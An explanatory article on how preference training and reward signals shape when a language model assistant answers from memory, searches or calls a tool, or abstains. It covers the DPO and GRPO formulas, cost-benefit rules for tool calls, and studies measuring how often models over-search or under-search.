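# How language models learn from preference signals when to search or call a tool

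## The choice between answering and looking something up

A language model assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude answers questions from its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and stores in its numerical weights. These weights stay fixed after training ends. Most assistants can now also use tools. In a tool call, the model writes a request to an outside program, such as a search engine or a calculator, and the result is added to the text the model is working from. For each question, an assistant with a tool must make a call decision, which is the choice of whether to use the tool. Developers teach this decision the same way they teach the rest of an assistant's behaviour, with worked examples, comparisons between answers, and rewards.

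An assistant with a web search tool should answer some questions directly, search for others, and abstain on others. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, it should simply answer, because the training text mentions Canberra so often that almost any recent model will name it correctly. If a user asks for the score of yesterday's cup final, it should search, because developers fixed its weights months ago and they cannot contain the score. If a user asks who won the presidential election of 2075, a search could return only forecasts and fiction, so the assistant should abstain by declining to name a winner and explaining that the election hasn't happened yet.

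Abstention also covers asking for a missing detail, such as which cup the user means. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025), a set of test questions about this choice, sorts responses into four types: a direct answer, a tool call, a follow-up question, and a statement that the available tools cannot answer the question. In one example, the model has access to a database of student records and the user asks for grades. The database sounds relevant but holds no grades, so the model should say it cannot help.

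Most questions are less clear-cut than these. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) gives the example of arithmetic, where a model may understand the operation but be unable to compute reliably when the numbers are too large. The size at which this happens varies between models. Smaller models store less knowledge, as Ross and colleagues point out, and gain more from tools. Searching every time to be safe costs money and makes the user wait. When Anthropic opened web search to outside developers, it charged $10 per 1,000 searches, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic adds web search to Claude API for real-time data and research*. A call is worth making when it improves the answer enough to justify the expense and delay, so the right choice depends on the model as well as the question.

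### What happens during a tool call

Before the model replies, the application puts a description of each available tool into the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, gives a typical set for a film assistant. Each tool has a name, a sentence on what it does, and a list of the arguments it accepts. The showtimes tool, for example, takes a film, a ZIP code and a date. A search tool can be simpler, with the query as its only argument. The model reads these descriptions as text, like everything else in the prompt.

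The model then writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and in many systems some of those tokens are special markers that open and close a tool call. *ToolGate* (2026), a paper on verifying tool use, locates the call decision at the opening marker. The model's current state determines the probability of writing that marker, and once it appears, the surrounding system switches from producing text to choosing and running a tool. Other systems have no dedicated marker and recognise a call by its format. In either case, the call decision is ordinary next-token prediction, so training can raise or lower the probability of a call as it can for any other text.

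The tool's name and arguments follow the marker, for instance a search tool and the query "cup final result" with yesterday's date. A program outside the model detects the call, runs it and appends the result to the context, the text on which the model bases its next tokens. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) describes how the model then continues writing with the result in its context and either makes another call or gives its final answer. Lambert condenses this loop into a few lines of code that stop at the first reply without a tool call, so when the model answers from memory, the loop stops on its first pass.

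Anthropic describes the same division of labour in its developer documentation. Claude determines from the prompt when to search, and Anthropic's servers run the searches and return the results, several times if necessary. The sample response in the documentation concerns the birth date of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. It contains a sentence announcing a search, the query, a list of results (with each page's title, address and age), and an answer with citations. A large model very probably has Shannon's birth date in its weights already, so the sample illustrates the format of a search call better than the need for one.

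Developers can also take the decision away from the model. Google's Gemini, for example, has settings that let the model choose, force a call or forbid calls. The model can learn when to call a tool only under the first setting.

### Deciding, querying and reading

An assistant needs three separate skills to answer well from a search. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes deciding whether and when to search, wording the queries, and using the results. An assistant can be right to look up the cup final but send a query that doesn't name the competition. It can also find the right page and copy the score from the wrong year.

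Deciding whether to search and using the results are separate skills, and a model can fail at one without failing at the other. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) documents a failure in which the model's weights held the correct value of an identifier, the search returned a different value, and a later step computed the final result from the wrong one. The model did not need that search. In another type of failure, every query came back without useful content and the model gave an empty answer, though without tools it might have answered correctly from memory. Searching was reasonable in that case because the question concerned an obscure historical fact. The final answer alone does not show which skill failed.

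Some researchers therefore separate the decision to use a tool from the tool call itself. *AdaSearch* (2025) has the model reason about whether its own knowledge is sufficient and then output yes or no before it writes any query. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) uses several versions of such a prompt, including one that asks whether the model needs help with the question and another that asks whether it knows the answer. With these prompts, researchers can compare a model's stated need for a tool with the calls it makes.

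### How training changes the decision

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning. They collect example prompts with good responses and adjust the weights to make each token of those responses more probable. If a response opens with a search, the marker that starts the search becomes more likely after similar questions. Developers normally don't train the model to predict the text that the tool returned, since it needs to learn to write queries, not search results. This kind of fine-tuning gives the model examples to imitate but no examples of what to avoid.

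Preference pairs supply the missing contrast. A pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. For the question about Australia, the chosen response might be "Canberra" and the rejected one a search followed by "Canberra". To turn such pairs into a training target, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a hidden score $r$ and makes the probability of preferring one response depend only on the difference between two scores:

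$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a one-point lead gives 73 percent, and a two-point lead gives 88 percent. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability.

A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers typically take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number for a whole response, and train it to minimise $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. This loss is small when the chosen response $y_w$ scores well above the rejected response $y_l$, and grows when the order is wrong. Because the score covers the whole response, it does not rate the decision to call a tool separately. When a person picks a response that includes a search, the vote also does not record whether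 they preferred it for the search, the correct answer or the row of links. The reward model can only infer the reason from patterns across many pairs.

The next step trains the assistant to write responses that score well, while holding it near its starting behaviour. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, in which $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model at the start:

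$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The weight τ, which most papers write as β, sets the price of moving. The limit is there because a reward model is accurate only for responses like those it has seen, and a model free to chase the score would soon leave that territory. The best solution to the objective has a simple form:

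$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a model searches on some question 20 percent of the time, and the reward model scores the searching response half a point above the direct one. If these are the only two responses available, training multiplies the odds of searching by $e^{0.5/\tau}$. The trained model then searches 29 percent of the time if τ is 1, and 97 percent of the time if τ is 0.1. When τ is small, and the limit therefore loose, a small difference in scores can make the model choose the same action almost every time.

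DPO, or direct preference optimization, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula above for the reward, which gives $r = \tau \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau \log Z(x)$. They then put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss on the assistant's own probabilities:

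$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\tau \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, and pushes harder on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. The loss depends only on the gap between the two. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected one faster, and that some researchers suspect the lost probability shifts to behaviour that appears in neither response. A model trained on pairs that prefer answering to searching might then drift towards something else, such as declining to answer.

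Reinforcement learning drops the fixed pairs and lets the model make its own attempts. The variant most relevant to tool use is GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The model makes $G$ attempts at one question, each attempt receives a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

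Training makes every token the model wrote in attempt $i$ more likely if this advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. A clipping rule keeps any single update small. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 attempts and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which applies the method to mathematics with tools, omits the penalty and takes its rewards from a program that checks answers against a rule.

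Suppose the assistant makes eight attempts at the cup final question, with a reward of 1 for a correct score and 0 otherwise. Two attempts search and get it right, while six guess and get it wrong. The searching attempts receive an advantage of about 1.7 and the guesses about −0.6, so the marker that opens a search becomes more likely. On the Australia question, all eight attempts are correct, and four of them searched first. Because the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and GRPO does not discourage the needless searches. GRPO also assigns one advantage to the whole attempt, so when a sensible decision to search is followed by a clumsy query and a wrong answer, it discourages both the decision and the query.

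### Three signals called "preference"

These formulas don't specify who or what chose the preferred response. In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues describe, people see two responses and pick one. Researchers have since used other labels in the same equations and still call them "preferences."

Human votes are the original signal. They are expensive, at a dollar or more per comparison by Lambert's estimate for 2026, and people often disagree. A vote also shows only that one response seemed better than the other, and both may be wrong.

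An AI judge is a language model that reads both responses and picks the better one, and it costs less than a cent per comparison. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI judgments have low noise and high bias. AI judges have favored longer responses and responses that resemble their own writing, and this kind of bias skews every label in the same direction.

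In outcome-built pairs, a rule, such as correctness or the number of calls, decides which response counts as chosen, so no judgment of taste is involved. Ross and colleagues built their training pairs this way. They started from existing questions with known tool calls and had a language model, Mixtral 8x22B, write altered versions, some missing a required detail and some that the tool could not answer. Each question therefore had a known correct type of response. The correct response became the chosen one, and a response of a wrong type became the rejected one. The researchers checked the quality of the generated data by hand as they refined their prompts, but nobody picked the better of two responses.

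Using a reward model does not necessarily mean learning from preferences. *DeepSeekMath* uses a reward model whose training labels came from a rule about whether the answer was correct.

Rules, AI judges and people can disagree about the same pair of responses. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. One response is just "Canberra", and the other runs a search and cites three pages before giving the same answer. A rule that checks correctness scores them equally, and a rule that breaks ties by counting tool calls picks the first. An AI judge that favors longer responses may pick the second. A person might choose either, depending on whether they see the links as diligence or clutter.

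Question answering with web pages was among the early uses of human votes on responses, but much of the later work on when to call a tool uses preference pairs built from outcomes or rewards computed by a rule. Those later results show how well a model can learn when to call a tool, as researchers defined it in advance, but not which responses people would vote for or what a model would learn from their votes.

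## When a tool call is worth making

To turn the trade-off between a better answer and the cost of a call into an exact rule, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, give every outcome a value. If the model takes action $a$ (answering from memory or calling the tool) and produces answer $y$, the value is

$$U(y,a) = R\cdot\mathbb{1}(y=y^*) - \lambda\,C(a)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(y=y^*)$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and $R$ is the value of a correct answer. $C(a)$ is the number of calls, tokens or seconds the action uses, and the weight λ converts that number into the same units as $R$.

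The model has to choose before it knows whether its answer will be correct, so it can only compare averages. Let $p_0$ be its probability of answering correctly without the tool and $p_1$ its probability with the tool. Answering from memory is worth $Rp_0 - \lambda C_0$ on average, and calling is worth $Rp_1 - \lambda C_1$. Calling is the better choice when

$$p_1 - p_0 > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,(C_1 - C_0)$$

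A tool call is worth making when the gain in accuracy is greater than the call's extra cost divided by the value of a correct answer. If a search costs one cent and a correct answer is worth 20 cents, the search has to add more than 5 percentage points. It is worth making if it raises accuracy from 40 to 50 percent, but not if it raises accuracy from 96 to 99 percent.

In *SearchHorizonBench*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) measured how search affects accuracy and token use on 400 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. Allowing a DeepSeek model to search raised its success rate from 69.38 to 73.56 percent and its average token use from 1,069 to 6,829. At $1 per million tokens, the extra tokens cost a little under 0.6 cents per question. Searching every time is therefore better than never searching if a correct answer is worth more than about 14 cents. If each question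 also took one search at Anthropic's price of one cent, the break-even value would be about 38 cents.

These are averages, and the gain varies greatly from question to question. On a larger set of 1,632 questions, Ning and colleagues estimated a mean gain of 5.7 points, with a standard deviation of 21.4. Many of those searches didn't help enough to justify making them, so a model that decided well for each question whether to search could do better than any fixed policy.

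### The value of information

*ToolGate* traces this kind of reasoning to the value of information, a concept that the decision theorist Ronald Howard set out in 1966. As an example, Howard asked how much a construction company bidding for a contract should pay to learn the lowest rival bid. It should pay no more than the amount by which knowing that bid would raise its expected profit.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, adapt the idea to a language model deciding whether to ask its user a question $q$. Write $\mathrm{EU}(a)$ for the expected value of action $a$ given what the model knows now, and $\mathrm{EU}(a \mid z)$ for its expected value after reply $z$:

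$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_z P(z)\,\max_a \mathrm{EU}(a \mid z) \;-\; \max_a \mathrm{EU}(a)$$

For each possible reply, the model finds the best action it could then take. It averages the values of those actions and subtracts the value of the best action available now. If the difference exceeds the penalty for asking, the model should ask. The same formula covers a search if $z$ stands for the search results. Information that could not change the answer has no value, so a model that is certain Canberra is the capital of Australia gains nothing by looking it up.

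Whether a question is worth asking depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. Dong and colleagues combined a game of guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with a medical diagnosis, worth 10. Asking whenever confidence falls below a fixed threshold ignores this difference in stakes. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the best fixed threshold scored 11.49, and the value-of-information method scored 14.14.

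In Howard's theory, information never has negative value, because the decision maker can always ignore it. Language models cannot reliably ignore text in their context. *ToolGate* demonstrates this by giving a model that answers questions about images a fake detector report about an object that was in the picture. The model gave a probability of 0.99 that the object was visible when the report confirmed it, but only 0.14 when the report denied it. An instruction to distrust tool outputs that contradicted the image raised the lower figure only to 0.46. So $p_1$ can be lower than $p_0$ for a language model, and a call can do harm even if it takes no time or money.

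### Need, utility and affordability

*To Call or Not to Call* separates three issues that the inequality combines. A model answers each question once without the tool and once when required to use it. These responses receive scores $s_0$ and $s_1$, respectively, each from 0 to 1.

- **Need** is a yes-or-no matter: the model needs help if $s_0$ falls below a threshold for acceptable quality.
- **Utility** is the difference $s_1 - s_0$, which is negative when the tool makes the response worse.
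- **Affordability** concerns whether the utility justifies the cost of the call, or a place among a limited number of calls.

The utility of a tool call, $s_1 - s_0$, can't exceed $1 - s_0$, the shortfall in the score without the tool, because no score can exceed 1. A model that scores 0.7 unaided can gain at most 0.3. If a model already has a perfect score, the tool can only leave that score unchanged or lower it. A call is not worth making if its penalty exceeds the shortfall, however good the tool is.

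A model that does poorly without a tool has more room to improve, but the tool may not help. In one of the paper's tests, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B wrote a paragraph about each of 500 people, places and other entities, and was scored on the share of its claims that were correct. The researchers sorted the scores into low, middle and high bands, and counted the model as needing help wherever it scored below the high band. It needed help with 350 entities, and search raised its score to a higher band for 154 of them. Search also dropped its score to a lower band for 48 of the 150 entities it already described well.

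*CoBRA* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that harder questions don't always benefit more from tool use. The researchers trained two versions of one small model, one to answer from memory and the other to consult Wikipedia, and subtracted a penalty for tool use from each version's score. The Wikipedia version scored higher far more often on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, than on 2WikiMultiHop, where the memory version was well ahead even though the questions require several steps of reasoning.

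Sometimes the model failed both with the tool and from memory. Zou and colleagues did not count these questions as wins for memory, even though answering from memory used fewer resources. The inequality rules out the call in these cases, but the model still gives a wrong answer when it might do better to give none.

### Adding the option to abstain

So far a wrong answer has been worth the same as no answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Abstaining makes sense only if mistakes carry a penalty. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores $-w$, and abstaining scores 0. A model that is correct with probability $p$ can then expect

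$$p - w(1-p) = (1+w)\,p - w$$

from answering, which is positive when $p$ exceeds $w/(1+w)$. With a penalty of 2, the model should answer only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be right.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests of language models state this threshold in their instructions. A threshold of $t$ is optimal when the penalty for a mistake is $t/(1-t)$, so a threshold of 90 percent requires a penalty of 9. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale, where a correct answer earns $1-t$ and a mistake loses $t$. At a threshold of 85 percent, these amounts are 0.15 and 0.85.

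Searching is a third option. If a search deducts $c$ from the score and the model answers afterwards, the expected score is $(1+w)p_1 - w - c$. The table compares the options for three questions, with a penalty of $w = 2$ and a deduction of $c = 0.05$.

| Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Answer directly | Search, then answer | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | −0.20 | 0.35 | 0 | Search |
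| 95% | 93% | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0 | Answer directly |
| 30% | 50% | −1.10 | −0.55 | 0 | Abstain |

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −2, and a search subtracts 0.05, the value of searching depends on how much it improves accuracy. On a question the model answers correctly 60 percent of the time without search and 80 percent with it, a direct answer scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on average, while searching scores 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35. On a question it answers correctly 95 percent of the time without search and 93 percent with it, a direct answer scores 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, while searching scores 0.93 − 0.14 − 0.05 = 0.74. Searching would score lower on the second question even without the 0.05 penalty, because it lowers accuracy.

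Search raises accuracy by 20 points on both questions, from 30 to 50 percent on one and from 60 to 80 percent on the other. The model should still abstain on the first, because it would be wrong half the time even after searching. When the model can abstain, a call is worth making only if it leads to a better expected result than both abstaining and answering directly.

A model can also wait for the results before it decides whether to answer. Suppose that on the 30 percent question the search finds a useful page half the time. The model is right 90 percent of the time with the page and 10 percent of the time without it, which still averages 50 percent. If it answers only when it finds the page, it scores an average of 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7, on half its attempts and zero on the rest. That averages 0.35, or 0.30 after subtracting 0.05 for the search, so searching is now the best choice. The formula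 from Dong and colleagues includes this gain because it picks the best action separately for each possible result. The model only gets this gain if it can recognise a useless page.

The penalty for wrong answers also makes small gains in accuracy more valuable. If the model would answer with or without searching, each mistake it avoids spares it the penalty and earns the reward for a correct answer. A search that lowers the score by 0.05 then needs to raise accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points to make up for it, compared with 5 if there were no penalty.

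### Spending a limited number of calls

Some systems limit the number of calls instead of penalizing each one. If every call counts equally toward a limit of $K$, the model should use its calls on the questions with the largest positive gains, up to $K$ of them. Suppose calls on five questions would give gains of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.2. With a limit of two, the model should make calls for the first two questions, for a total gain of 0.8. With a limit of four, it should make only three calls, because no other question has a positive gain.

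A model that receives questions one at a time can't sort them this way. If the same five questions arrive in reverse order and it searches whenever a search seems useful, it may use both calls on the questions with gains of −0.2 and 0, and do worse than if it had never searched. *To Call or Not to Call* evaluates models under a budget by counting only the first $K$ calls they choose to make. A fixed penalty per call can help, since the model can apply it to each question as it arrives. Any penalty between 0.1 and 0.3 would select the same two questions as a budget of two, provided the model can estimate the gains.

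Qian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Active RAG Retrieve?*, measured how much it matters which questions a model retrieves passages for. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, adds retrieved passages to a model's prompt. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 2,000 multi-step questions from memory and then again from five retrieved paragraphs. The paragraphs turned a wrong answer into a right one on 31.9 percent of questions and a right answer into a wrong one on 4.0 percent, so accuracy rose from 15.4 to 43.4 percent. The researchers told the model to use only the paragraphs the second time, which may explain some of the new errors.

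They then allowed retrieval on only half of the questions. Choosing that half at random gave 27.9 percent accuracy, and the best methods for ranking the questions gave about 33 percent. A perfect choice, made with hindsight, gave 45.9 percent, more than retrieving every time, because it left out the questions on which retrieval does harm.

### When the cost weight or the estimates are wrong

If λ is zero, the right side of the inequality is zero, so any gain justifies a call. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a gain of 0.0001, or one more correct answer for every 10,000 calls. At a cent per search, that answer would cost $100. A model that makes such calls is applying the rule correctly but with λ set too low, and training that rewards only correct answers sets λ to zero.

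Choosing when to call a tool helps little when calls are free. Ning and colleagues tested a selector that got to see two trial runs with search and two without, at no charge, before choosing whether to search. With tokens priced at zero, it did no better than searching on every question. With tokens at $1 per million and a correct answer worth 20 cents, it beat the best fixed policy by 2.49 points, where 100 points is the value of one correct answer. Nearly all of that gain came from identifying which questions a search would help, rather than which searches would be expensive.

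The rule also fails when the model's estimate of $p_0$ or $p_1$ is wrong. Zeng and colleagues describe models that underestimate their own knowledge and treat the tool as almost infallible. For example, one question in the table has accuracies of 95 percent without search and 93 percent with it. If the model estimates them at 70 and 99 percent, it calculates an expected payoff of 0.10 from answering directly and 0.92 from searching. It therefore searches, and gets 0.11 less on average than if it had answered directly. The opposite mistake leads to under-calling. The true accuracies on the first question are 60 and 80 percent. If the model estimates them at 90 and 85 percent, it answers directly and gets −0.20 on average instead of the 0.35 it would get by searching.

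The decision to search depends mostly on the difference between a model's estimated accuracy with search and without it. If the model underestimates both by the same amount, it still compares answering and searching correctly, though it may abstain when it should answer. Forecasts of the difference, however, are poor. Ning and colleagues asked models to predict their chances of success with and without search, then corrected these forecasts using past results. The corrected forecasts had 16.2 percent less error than a baseline that always predicted the average success rate, but nearly all of the improvement came from judging how hard each question was overall. The forecasts explained less than 2 percent of the variation in how much search helped, and training predictors on as many as 1,100 questions barely changed that. A model can therefore be well calibrated about whether it will get a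 question right and still predict poorly whether a search would help.

### Why utility is harder to judge than need

Whether a model needs a tool depends only on the model and the question, so running the model without the tool is enough to measure need. The tool's utility also depends on what it returns and how the model uses it. *To Call or Not to Call* accordingly finds that need is much easier to predict than utility.

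Qian and colleagues tested the same model on the same 500 questions but changed the source of the retrieved paragraphs. Accuracy without retrieval was 13.6 percent in both cases, so the model's need for retrieval did not change. When the retriever chose from a small set of paragraphs supplied with each question, accuracy with retrieval was 43.6 percent. When it used the same method to search a pool of 66,635 paragraphs, accuracy fell to 34.6 percent, and the share of questions where retrieval did harm rose from 3.4 to 5.8 percent.

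Calling a tool can make a model less accurate even when the tool never makes mistakes. *To Call or Not to Call* gave a calculator to Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, for word problems with large numbers. The model got 14 percent of the problems right when it could call the calculator on only a fifth of them, and 2 percent when it called the calculator on nearly all of them. The calculator's arithmetic was exact, but the model often misused it.

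As *ToolGate* points out, in ordinary use a model either makes a call or skips it, so the result of the other choice remains unknown. Researchers get around this by running the model both with and without the call, often several times because answers vary. When Ning and colleagues asked for the birthplace of the poet Leonard Nathan, the model was right in one of four attempts without search and in all four with it.

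A deployed assistant would have to spend tokens on such trial runs. Ning and colleagues tried a low-compute version, in which the model answered twice without searching and searched only if the answers disagreed. The answers agreed 65 percent of the time. Compared with searching on every question, this saved 3,451 tokens per question, but the two trial answers used 2,210, leaving a net saving of 1,241. Accuracy also fell by 1.87 points. With tokens priced at $1 per million and a correct answer valued at 20 cents, the policy did worse than always searching by the equivalent of 1.25 points of accuracy.

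## How often models call too much or too little

Comparing a model's scores with and without a tool shows which calls would help, but not whether the model would make them. *To Call or Not to Call* therefore also tested seven models on the same tasks while letting them choose whether to use the tool.

The table shows the share of correct claims in the paragraphs about 500 entities. The entities came from real ChatGPT conversations, and GPT-4o split each paragraph into claims and checked them on the web. The last column averages the higher of the no-search and forced-search scores for each entity, chosen after both were known.

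| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Share of entities it searched for | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 56% | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 95% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.83 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.88 |
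| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 92% | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94 |

The models' search rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent on the same questions, and no model scored higher by deciding for itself than by searching every time. Mistral lost the most from its own decisions, scoring 13 points lower because it never searched. However, another table in the paper lists 172 searches for Mistral on this task with the same score of 0.70, so its true search rate is uncertain. GPT-5.5 searched for about a third of the entities, with no measurable gain. Searching for all of them would have raised its score by about 0.01, so at a cent per search, doing so would pay only if a fully correct paragraph were worth at least about a dollar.

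GPT-OSS-120B was better at choosing when to search than its total suggests. It searched for 30 percent of the entities, which raised the average score by 0.11, or about 0.36 per search. Searching for the other 70 percent would have added only 0.04, or about 0.06 per search. If 0.1 were subtracted from an entity's score for each search, the model's own choices would score higher on average than always searching or never searching.

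GPT-OSS-120B searched both too little and too much when the task was repeated with Perplexity as the search engine. Searching raised the score to a higher band for 173 of the 500 entities, but the model skipped the search for 94 of those, more than half, and searched for the other 79. It also ran 65 searches that brought no such improvement, nearly half of all the searches it made.

The other search tasks gave different results. On 500 questions adapted from real user requests, forcing GPT-OSS-120B to search lowered its score from 0.53 to 0.45, while letting it choose raised the score to 0.57. On 314 short factual questions, such as which country produces Da Hong Pao tea, forcing GPT-5.5 to search lowered its score from 0.65 to 0.57, while letting it choose raised the score to 0.66. On the same short questions, searching raised the six open models' scores by 25 to 48 points, and five of them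 searched every time.

Mistral searched on about 80 percent of these short questions, after apparently never searching for the entities. The wording may explain the difference, because the entity prompt asked the model to tell the user "what you know about" each name, which reads like a request to answer from memory. Scoring also affected the entity results, because a paragraph with no checkable claims scored zero. A model that wrote that it did not recognise a product code therefore did as badly as one that invented a description. This makes searching for obscure names look more valuable than it would if such an admission received some credit.

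### Why hindsight overstates the room for improvement

GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 with it, but choosing the better option for each entity in hindsight would have given 0.94. The average of the higher scores equals the average of all the scores plus half the average gap between the two options, so GPT-5.5's two scores for an entity differed by about 0.17 on average. Searching raised the score for some entities and lowered it for others.

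Some of those differences are real effects of the search. When GPT-OSS-120B wrote about "Sky Blue" from memory, it described the colour and every claim was correct. When it searched, it found pages about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and the paragraph it then wrote scored 0.58.

Others are due to luck. GPT-5.5 ran at a setting that makes its wording vary between attempts, and a language model graded the claims. The open models ran at a setting that removes most of the variation in wording, though search results and grading can still vary. If a model had an 85 percent chance of answering any question correctly and the tool had no effect, picking the better of two attempts in hindsight would still give 98 percent. No method of deciding when to search could reach that figure, because it's impossible to predict from the questions which attempt will succeed. A fairer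 ceiling would subtract the gain from picking the better of two attempts without search.

*Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) tested one GPT-5.4 agent on the same 100 hard questions with each of three search engines. The agent answered 25, 25 and 26 questions correctly in the three runs, and it answered 44 correctly in at least one run. If success in one run were unrelated to success in the others, that total would be about 58. Chance could therefore explain much of the 44, and a system that picked the search engine in advance might not come close to that total.

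### Missed searches on recent facts

Questions about events after a model's training give clearer evidence of under-searching, because the model cannot have learned the answers. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models with the search tools their companies sell with them. The test had 200 multiple-choice questions written from news articles dated 17 and 18 November 2025, and 200 on widely known facts. Every question included the option "not enough information to answer."

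GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90 to 92 percent of the news questions and only 1 percent of the general ones. Mistral Small searched on just 39 of the 191 news questions (20 percent) and got 38 of them right. On the 152 where it didn't search, it chose "not enough information" 90 times, answered correctly 42 times and answered wrongly 20 times. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast were right on about 85 percent of the news questions they searched for, which suggests that Mistral Small could have correctly answered most of the 110 it left unanswered or got wrong if it had searched.

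The two models that searched often rarely gave confident wrong answers without searching. Each did so on 1 percent of news questions, compared with 10.5 percent for Mistral. Mistral more often responded that it lacked the information, without using the available search tool. This would be less harmful to a user than a false answer, but it is still under-calling.

The wording of a question strongly affected whether the models searched. About 58 percent of the news questions contained a time cue, such as "2025" or "recent". GPT-5 mini searched on 98 percent of the questions with a cue and 82 percent of those without one. For Grok 4 Fast the rates were 99 and 77 percent, and for Mistral they were 34 and 2 percent. These models seem to rely partly on such cues, so they are most likely to fail to search when a user asks about a new fact without a time cue.

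The comparison between products is less reliable. Most models received an instruction to search only for current information or obscure facts, but a coding error prevented GPT-5 mini from receiving it. The researchers couldn't tell when Gemini 2.5 Flash had searched, and they had doubts about their count for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the only model that did not search less on questions without a cue. Models could also guess the answers to some news questions. With search switched off, they were right 69 to 79 percent of the time when they did answer, so skipping a search did not always lead to a wrong answer.

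In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with results updated in August 2026. On 288 questions whose answers had changed since training, such as who now runs a company, the models searched often but answered only 61 to 71 percent correctly. Kale attributes most of the errors to poor queries and choices of source, rather than to poor use of the search results. The same models scored 85 to 91 percent with a separate pipeline built on Google Search, so the answers were available online.

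Kale also asked 783 questions about older facts, assuming the models could answer them without searching. But without search, Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 41 percent right and GPT-5 got 76 percent. A fact can predate a model's training and still be missing from its weights, so counting every search on these questions as unnecessary would greatly overstate how often the models over-search.

The models tended to skip searches on the easier questions. When Haiku 4.5 had search available but did not use it, 79 percent of its answers were right, compared with 41 percent over the full set. The other 21 percent were wrong, while GPT-5 mini was wrong on about 6 percent of the questions it answered from memory.

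### Stale memories and unopened pages

A skipped search counts as under-searching only if the search would have helped. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested this by giving models outdated sports claims, such as one that named a footballer's former club as the current one, and a list of search results they could open. Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims, all without opening a page. When the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt, it endorsed none.

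With access to the page, GPT-OSS-20B improved almost as much, from 11 errors in 47 claims to 1 in 50. The smaller Qwen3-8B only halved its errors, from 16 in 49 claims to 8 in 49. Gemma failed after the search results had appeared, so a system that counts searches would record no missed search, even though the model never read the evidence.

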